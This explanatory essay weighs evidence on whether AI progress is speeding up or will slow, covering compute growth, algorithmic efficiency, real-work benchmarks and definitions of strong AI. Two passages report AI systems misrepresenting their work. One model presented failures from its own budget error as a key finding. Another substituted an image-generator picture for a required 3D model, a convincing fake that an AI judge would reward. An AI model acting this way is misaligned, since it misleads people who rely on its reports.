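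Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures of model quality, and details of what might hold progress back. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes him calling the causes of the speed-up "commercially sensitive". METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

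Some of the missing evidence concerns diminishing returns. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of those limits changed several times during the investigation as it got more information. The conclusion also doesn't cover limits further ahead, such as the cost of ever more compute.

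### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in capability gains. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate up to October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The lab's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Weeks later, The News International quoted the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, which seems at odds with the October report.

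OpenAI falls between the two. Its own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year, though the gap may mean little because the two indexes differ. One leading company reports that its pace has roughly doubled, OpenAI reports a pace slightly above the industry's, another reports a steady pace, and none has reported a slowdown.

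OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also estimates how often its coding agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The results vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run, but in only 25 per cent of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

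The cost has risen even faster than the success rate. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Agents' combined working time per researcher had grown elevenfold, from 4 hours to about 46 hours per calendar day. A company that gets perhaps a sixth more progress from so much extra machine labour is seeing steeply diminishing returns. Some of the benefit may not have shown up yet, though, because research takes months to reach a finished model.

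### Naam's objection about real tasks

Naam accepts that benchmark scores are rising exponentially, but argues that they badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Using data from Google and OpenAI, he estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. By his estimates, the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, are more than 100 times too long.

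Part of the gap between benchmarks and real work was predictable. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and someone who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time. The remaining three- or fourfold difference is plausible too, because benchmark tasks are tidier than ordinary work. If the gap stayed the same size, it would not affect the rate of improvement. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at a doubling every 3.5 months, real work would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half.

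Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check with the formula for time horizons, if the typical task in each group takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | about 50 minutes | about 130 minutes |
| 80 per cent horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which is a doubling every five months. That is slower than the recent trend on METR's tasks but faster than the seven-month doubling time METR originally found. The 80 per cent horizon hardly changed, which supports Naam's view, but it is the weaker estimate because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. A change in what researchers delegate could distort either estimate.

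If the pattern is real, OpenAI's agents are getting much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. Progress would then feel slow to a business that needs work done right the first time, even while benchmark scores rose quickly. The pattern still would not show that progress is slowing, because nobody has comparable data from real work in earlier years.

### How past forecasts turned out

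Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

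Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Revenue is a useful check on benchmarks because customers have little reason to pay for models that score well but don't help them. It is an imperfect check because it also grows when existing models reach new customers.

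Repeated underestimates of progress are evidence against the view that a slowdown is already under way. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September. These errors don't show that the next forecast of a slowdown will be wrong too, and several people who expect one, including Ord, date most of it to 2027 or later.

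## What happens if compute stops growing

Returns to compute have always diminished, yet yearly progress has not slowed. Both are possible because developers have multiplied their compute by a roughly constant factor each year. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points on an open-ended scale of ability. A developer that increases its compute tenfold every year gains ten points every year, but the fifth year's ten points take 10,000 times as much compute as the first year's. If the developer then stops increasing its compute, the gains from compute stop too.

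A limit on how long anyone can keep multiplying compute gives the sceptic a better version of step 1 than any disappointing test score, because the argument then doesn't depend on a below-trend result or a flaw in language models. How much progress would slow depends on how much of it comes from better methods.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Each year, developers spend about 3.5 times as much on training, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times more chip performance than the year before.

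Algorithmic progress adds to the effect of more compute. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, using it has the same effect as tripling the compute. Researchers therefore multiply training compute by the efficiency gain and call the result effective compute.

Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho collects published figures of 3 to 20 times a year, with margins of error that run from almost nothing to several hundred. His best guess, which includes reinforcement learning (RL), is 10 times a year, and he thinks anything from 2 to 50 is plausible. The gain is hard to measure mainly because few models have both a known training compute and a score on a test that stayed useful for years. In one fairly clean comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same compute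 to train as the much older GPT-3 and did far better on MMLU, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four times a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. This is the product of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, rounded down. The paper's figure for compute alone, 3.75 (hardware times investment), is lower than Epoch AI's, but its threefold figure for algorithmic efficiency matches much of the literature.

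### The slowdown calculation

With compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed amount of ability, the yearly gain is proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor. Suppose compute goes flat and efficiency keeps improving at its old rate. The new pace, as a share of the old one, is:

ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10 / 2.71 ≈ 0.41

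If compute stopped growing, progress would slow to about 41 per cent of its present pace, so an advance that would have taken four years would take nearly ten. The annual gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would fall from 14 points to a little under 6. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a five-point gain corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, so the time horizon would double about every ten or eleven months instead of every four.

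Developers could also freeze their budgets and keep buying better chips. Compute would then still grow by about half each year. The table gives the remaining pace in both cases, for several estimates of efficiency:

| Efficiency gain per year | Pace if compute is flat | Pace if spending is flat |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 30% | 47% |
| 3× | 41% | 55% |
| 10× | 59% | 69% |
| 50× | 71% | 78% |

The faster efficiency improves, the less the growth of compute matters, so on Ho's best guess the slowdown would be fairly mild.

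The assumption of a fixed gain has some support. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, mostly inferring their time horizons from benchmark scores. Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the horizon by a similar factor, over a range of about four orders of magnitude. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text. Correcting for that improved the fit. The researchers do not consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

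Progress would slow gradually. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a better algorithm helps only the compute used from then on, because it cannot improve past training. In the post's model, effective compute keeps growing quickly for a while after a freeze, and its growth then slows to the rate at which efficiency improves.

### Algorithms that need scale

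The weakest assumption in the calculation is that algorithmic efficiency would keep improving at the same rate. Some algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning they help a great deal in large training runs but little in small ones. If compute stops growing, the benefit from these algorithms stops growing too.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the benefit of better algorithms depends on compute. They trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the network design commonly used for language before the transformer. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated that switching to the transformer gave a 352-fold benefit. The smaller innovations they tested,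 such as new activation functions and ways of encoding a token's position, gave a similar benefit at every size and less than a tenfold gain altogether.

One study accounted for a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute, the transformer and the better balance between parameters and text that Hoffmann's group found. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas therefore came from existing ideas becoming more valuable as compute grew. The study illustrates this with a series of ever-larger models that share one design, a transformer in which only part of the network handles each token. The design appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant.

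The experiments were very small, with the largest models having under 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM result involves extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else since 2023.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares efficiency gains under growing and fixed compute, using an earlier version of the same study with larger totals. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP it would have doubled about every 13 months, or grown 1.9 times a year instead of 3.3. With those rates, the slowdown calculation gives ln 1.9 / ln 16.5, or about 23 per cent of the old pace. Even that may be too high, because almost all the progress at fixed compute came from the transformer, which was a one-time advance.

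Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the correction should be much smaller. His paper *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) is about whether AI systems could improve themselves ever faster on a fixed stock of chips, which raises the same problem. He argues that the size of the bias depends on the age of the algorithm researchers use for comparison. Comparing against an LSTM makes recent progress look far too fast, because compute has grown so much since researchers relied on LSTMs. The bias is smaller when they compare against last year's algorithms, because compute has had only a year to grow.

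He gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, using better algorithms. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the newer algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should also try the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times. Using 2.5 instead of 3.3 would reduce the 41 per cent to about 31.

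Davidson guesses that companies measure their own progress this way every few months and that their figures therefore contain little bias. That is reasonable for internal figures, but the published threefold estimate is more prone to bias because it comes from comparing models across about a decade. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

His correction also covers only the gains from algorithms already found. Forethought describes a second effect, where each increase in scale makes new algorithms worth finding. During a long freeze, researchers might run out of ideas that work at the frozen scale. But a freeze at today's scale would leave them far more to find than a freeze at 2017's scale would have, though nobody knows how much more.

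### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson reports that he and his colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and found that the largest took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

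Whitfill's group built a model of what happens if experiments are the only bottleneck:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

In this model, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if E grows too, because each improvement in A makes the next one harder. In the long run, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's growth rate, so halving compute growth eventually halves time horizon growth.

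If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow too. Suppose β is 1 and efficiency is improving threefold a year when compute stops growing. Efficiency would then improve about 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Overall progress would fall to 27 per cent of its old pace in the first year, 16 per cent in the second and 11 per cent in the third. Other values of β would make the decline faster or slower, but for any β above zero, progress would fall below 41 per cent of its old pace.

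Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. These dates are based on the old seven-month doubling time, and horizons have grown faster since, so the delays are more informative than the dates. The model also assumes that extra researchers would make no difference.

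### Whether AI researchers could make up the loss

If compute stopped growing, efficiency would have to improve fifteenfold a year to keep progress at its old pace. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 2.5 times as fast as a threefold yearly gain.

METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that better algorithms could make up for a freeze in training compute, at least in theory. Progress there has run at about 1.9 times its earlier pace, and METR did not attribute the speed-up to faster growth in training compute. If Anthropic's training compute has grown fivefold a year throughout and better algorithms supplied all the extra progress, algorithmic efficiency is now improving about 3.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic could then freeze its training compute and still progress about 30 per cent faster than it did a year ago. However, METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of only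 1.3 times, in which case a freeze would reduce progress to about 70 per cent of the earlier pace.

The problem with this arithmetic is that compute was never frozen. Anthropic's researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, and their algorithms were producing gains at a growing scale. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson takes the finding as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. It does not test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. It also does not show how much progress depends on algorithms that need scale. He still considers compute bottlenecks "very plausible".

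The LessWrong post is more pessimistic about AI labour. It modifies the AI Futures Model, a mathematical forecast of AI development, to compare two companies whose compute has stopped growing, one of which first lost 90 per cent of it. That company takes about six times as long to make the same progress, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. Progress in this model depends so heavily on experiments that AI labour cannot make up for the lost compute. But one of the model's most important numbers, the effect of experiment compute on software progress, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

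Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A weaker loop could still soften a slowdown, because AI labour could replace part of the lost growth for years even if each round of improvement was smaller than the last. Ho also points out that the compute bottleneck may be weaker where progress comes from better data, such as better practice tasks for RL. Experts still disagree widely on these questions, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that only experiments are likely to narrow the disagreement.

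### Money, chips and electricity

Compute is still growing, but its growth has several limits. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) cites leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. If costs of that size grew 3.5-fold a year, they would pass $400 billion in three years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the whole AI industry's capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion a year.

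The leading companies have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only while the leaders' share of chips rises or they devote more of their chips to training. Once neither can rise further, growth in training compute will depend on total chip production. If training compute then grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency still grew threefold, progress would run at 74 per cent of its present pace (ln 7.5 / ln 15). A slowdown of this kind is more likely to come next than a complete stop.

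Training runs have also grown longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. In *Longest training run*, Epoch AI finds that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

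Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer investing $3 billion in compute has to wait one or two years for a data centre, while a $300 billion investment would require a new chip factory, which takes four or five years. Investors in the largest projects therefore have to commit their money before they know how much the previous generation of models was worth.

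The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough electricity for about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The biggest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be about 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 in a little over a year, well short of the fivefold trend. Developers who want to stay on that trend may have to train one model across several sites.

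Growth in compute does not seem about to stop, and Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030. Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch considers 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times more, feasible by the end of the decade. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach that level in under four years. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, says it is plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress before 2030, but also that progress will continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

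### Text

If parameters and training tokens grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann's group advised, fivefold annual growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. The amount of text people write doesn't grow that fast. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares the AI boom to the early web, which spread quickly because computers and telephone lines were already in place. AI companies likewise started with a huge stock of digital text and factories that already made suitable chips, but they can use up that head start only once.

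Ho describes developers shifting from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text written by other models, and he thinks better data may explain much of the measured gain in efficiency. In an early example, the small model DistilBERT learned from a larger one and kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first. Imitation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but Ho notes that it does not by itself give a developer better abilities for the same compute.

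Synthetic data can be more useful in mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the answers, so a shortage of text is more serious for subjects such as history or management.

### Whether people will keep paying

Compute could also level off because buyers no longer think the next model is worth its price. Raffel, a computer scientist, borrows an aviation comparison from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. When Boeing began developing the 747 in about 1965, airliners had been getting faster for years, and the company's main hope was a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Engineers could build faster aircraft, but few passengers would pay dramatically more to halve the time of an Atlantic crossing.

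Raffel wonders whether language models will go the same way. The ability to solve open problems in mathematics is not much help to someone who wants a taco recipe, and small models that run on a home computer already do useful programming. He suspects that a model big enough for most purposes would be much smaller than today's largest, and that developers might do better to shrink the models they have.

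The comparison works well for everyday questions but less well for difficult work, because a slower aircraft still reaches New York, whereas a weaker model may never finish the job. Buyers of compute have not lost interest so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. An investor who believed that another hundredfold increase in compute would produce strong AI would have a much better reason to pay for it than any airline had to pay for speed.

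## What separates weak AI from strong AI

Whether another hundredfold increase in compute could produce strong AI depends on what "strong AI" means. Philosophers and forecasters use the term for quite different things, so an argument that AI will stay weak in one sense can be mistaken for proof that it will stay weak in the other.

### Searle's distinction

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* to separate two claims about computers. Weak AI is the claim that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state and test theories precisely. Strong AI is the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind and understands things.

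Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to work out which symbols to pass back. His answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer only follows rules of this kind, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the man is just one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

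In the thought experiment, the room answers as well as a native speaker. The dispute is over whether there is a mind behind the answers, so neither side's view gives a reason to expect AI to fail at any particular task.

### General and narrow ability

By 2005, the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" to mean general ability, and most forecasters now use it that way. In this sense, a program that recommends videos is weak AI no matter how good its recommendations are.

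A system can be strong in one sense and weak in the other. A program that did every desk job as well as the people who do it now, but had no inner life, would be strong AI to a forecaster. It would not support the claim Searle attacked, that a program can have a mind. A program that reproduced a mouse's brain so faithfully that it had a mouse's experiences would prove Searle wrong, if such a program is possible, but a forecaster would still call it weak because it couldn't add a column of figures.

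Only ability matters to the question of how far off strong AI is. A program that could do a scientist's job would speed up science whether or not it understood anything.

### A matter of degree or of kind

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of general ability. A "competent" system outperforms half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them. The researchers put the chatbots of the time on the bottom level, "emerging", which they compared to an unskilled person. On a scale like this, a system becomes strong by getting better at more tasks, and there may be no obvious moment when that happens. Narayanan (2026) similarly argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

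Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks weak and strong AI differ in kind. His 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* described people who expect language models to level off before they can radically change the world, and he counted himself among them. In June 2026 he stood by the post but withdrew the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines show no sign of levelling off. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 one, but none of them is any closer to doing anything except playing chess. He now claims that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that are too important to do without.

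Byrnes adds that a chess engine would "plateau" at 50 per cent on a test made half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. That score averages full marks on chess and zero on trivia, so it depends on the mix of questions. With nine chess puzzles for every trivia question, the same engine would score 90 per cent. Benchmarks that are mostly mathematics and code could overstate a language model's ability in the same way. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is general. A better guide is whether the low scores are rising, and Stockfish's trivia score stays at zero in every version.

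If language models are like Stockfish, there should be important skills at which new models are no better than old ones. Researchers have proposed many candidates, but newer models have improved at most of them. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that 44 per cent of the findings had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34 per cent had weakened. The expired findings were mostly about mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters or missing a fact in the middle of a long document. In one 2023 study, 55 per cent of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, whereas recent models rarely invent citations.

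The remaining 22 per cent of findings had persisted or grown stronger, and those mostly concerned preferences and judgement. For example, models used as graders still favour their own work. Queen and Zou's list includes only effects that researchers could demonstrate in a short experiment, so it is not a fair sample of important skills. But it suggests that any lasting weakness would be in preferences and judgement.

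Byrnes does not say in the post which skills he has in mind, because he thinks publishing his reasons could bring dangerous AI sooner. Outsiders therefore can't check his version of the claim against new models. He also doesn't think the claim means strong AI is far off, since another method could produce it within 10 or 20 years.

### Mathematics and office work

If strong AI only has to surpass experts at something difficult, the mathematical results of autumn 2026 show that it already exists. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest problems in FrontierMath. The newsletter Latent Space reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced at the model's launch that artificial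 general intelligence had arrived.

Models look much weaker when they have to do an ordinary job. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to hand his own work to AI. It failed every task, though he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial by his colleagues, who gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against the standards they apply to people. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. All their work would have needed revision or been rejected if a colleague had handed it in.

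GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A competent researcher might also set the budget too low, but would probably wonder why a fifth of the runs had produced no answer.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in its November round met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 17-point difference shows that the index doesn't measure something an employer would care about. Fable 5.2's higher score also suggests that some language models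 are closer to having that ability than others.

An 82 per cent score may be further from a finished job than it sounds, because the whole job is right only if every part is. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 65 per cent of the time would get the whole task right about 1 time in 75. At 82 per cent it would succeed about 1 time in 7, and at 95 per cent about 3 times in 5. Real tasks are messier, but a model can still improve steadily for years while an employer sees only rejected work, and then become useful quite quickly.

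Epoch AI's trial is also biased towards failure. Its staff removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and they now partly automate that step. If tasks leave the trial once a model can do them, only tasks that models fail will remain. The fact that no model passed any task is therefore weaker evidence of the models' limits than it seems, but the tasks still make up a good deal of work that Epoch AI has to pay people to do.

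### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers a much wider range of work. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The index is the percentage of projects on which the judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

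The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Unlike Stockfish's trivia score, the top score on this index rose quickly over those 13 months, although a sceptic could reasonably have said at the start that AI had hardly begun to do this kind of work.

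The rise up to mid-2026 came from improvements to the set-up as well as better models. Each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised its work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. This matters little to a buyer, since anyone can use the same set-up, but it means that the 2025 models already had some of the ability.

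The Remote Labor Index also casts doubt on the idea that tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty for AI. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, which holds for software. On the index, though, models' success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A model with a time horizon of several days could therefore still fail at a ten-minute job, so a longer horizon on software tasks doesn't necessarily mean broader ability.

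### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

One explanation for this unevenness is that models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

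One reason to expect such a gap is that reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can score a proof or a piece of code, but a floor plan is hard to score reliably. The Remote Labor Index tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge, tuning it until it matched their verdicts on older models. The AI judge was far too generous to new models, accepting 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. The 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 made the picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. Using the AI judge for training would reward convincing fakes.

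METR had mostly tested software work until November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the results. METR's researchers asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

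Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a larger experiment in which 936 AI agents spent 12 weeks doing AI research. People set the broad themes, and the agents chose the questions and methods. In blind comparisons with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. About 89 per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20 per cent of the agents'.

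The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did take original mathematics, but Bernhard Riemann had posed the question 167 years earlier, and a computer could check the answer. The 936 agents, by contrast, had to decide what was worth asking. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar weakness in everyday use. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

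There is good evidence of a gap between verifiable and open-ended work, but less evidence that the gap is growing. Models have improved at both, and nobody has a scale that covers the two. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Naam points out that benchmark designers prefer tasks that a machine can grade, which biases the tests towards well-defined problems. Most recorded progress is therefore on verifiable tasks, and some progress on open-ended ones may go unrecorded.

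### How the verdict changes with the definition

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, defines AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs, since using a computer is only one of the tasks in them. By that definition, he judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, and he calls it jagged because its weak points are so unevenly spread.

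Mollick asked the model to find an open question in his own field and write a paper on it. The paper estimated that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17 per cent when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, without a matching rise in later business activity. Mollick thought it was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but it ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. When he asked for a website based on a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game. The model did not detect any of these problems itself, though each took minutes to fix once he pointed it out. These are one expert's impressions of tasks he chose, but they agree closely with Epoch AI's findings.

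Several definitions in common use give different answers for the same models:

| What counts as strong AI | The best models of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Surpassing leading experts at some intellectual task | Yes, but so did a chess computer in 1997 |
| Matching most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer | Almost, in Mollick's judgement |
| Matching a paid professional on most freelance projects | Not yet: 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index |
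| Doing an employee's regular tasks to the employer's standard | No, on any task in Epoch AI's November trial |
| Matching people across nearly all cognitive work, including learning new kinds of work | No |

A company president who says that strong AI has arrived and a critic who says that it is still far off may therefore agree about everything the models can do. The argument for a distant strong AI depends on the last definition, which is also the most demanding. Even if that kind of AI is far off, AI that does most freelance work could arrive soon.

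### The complaint about moving goals

AI researchers have complained for decades that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. People used to say that only a truly intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion. After Deep Blue did, they decided that chess didn't require much intelligence.

In *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, Bailey defends the critics. People had assumed that a machine would have to play chess the way humans do, using many general abilities, but Deep Blue showed that weak AI was enough. Bailey concludes that solving a task that only seemed to need strong AI implies nothing about progress towards strong AI.

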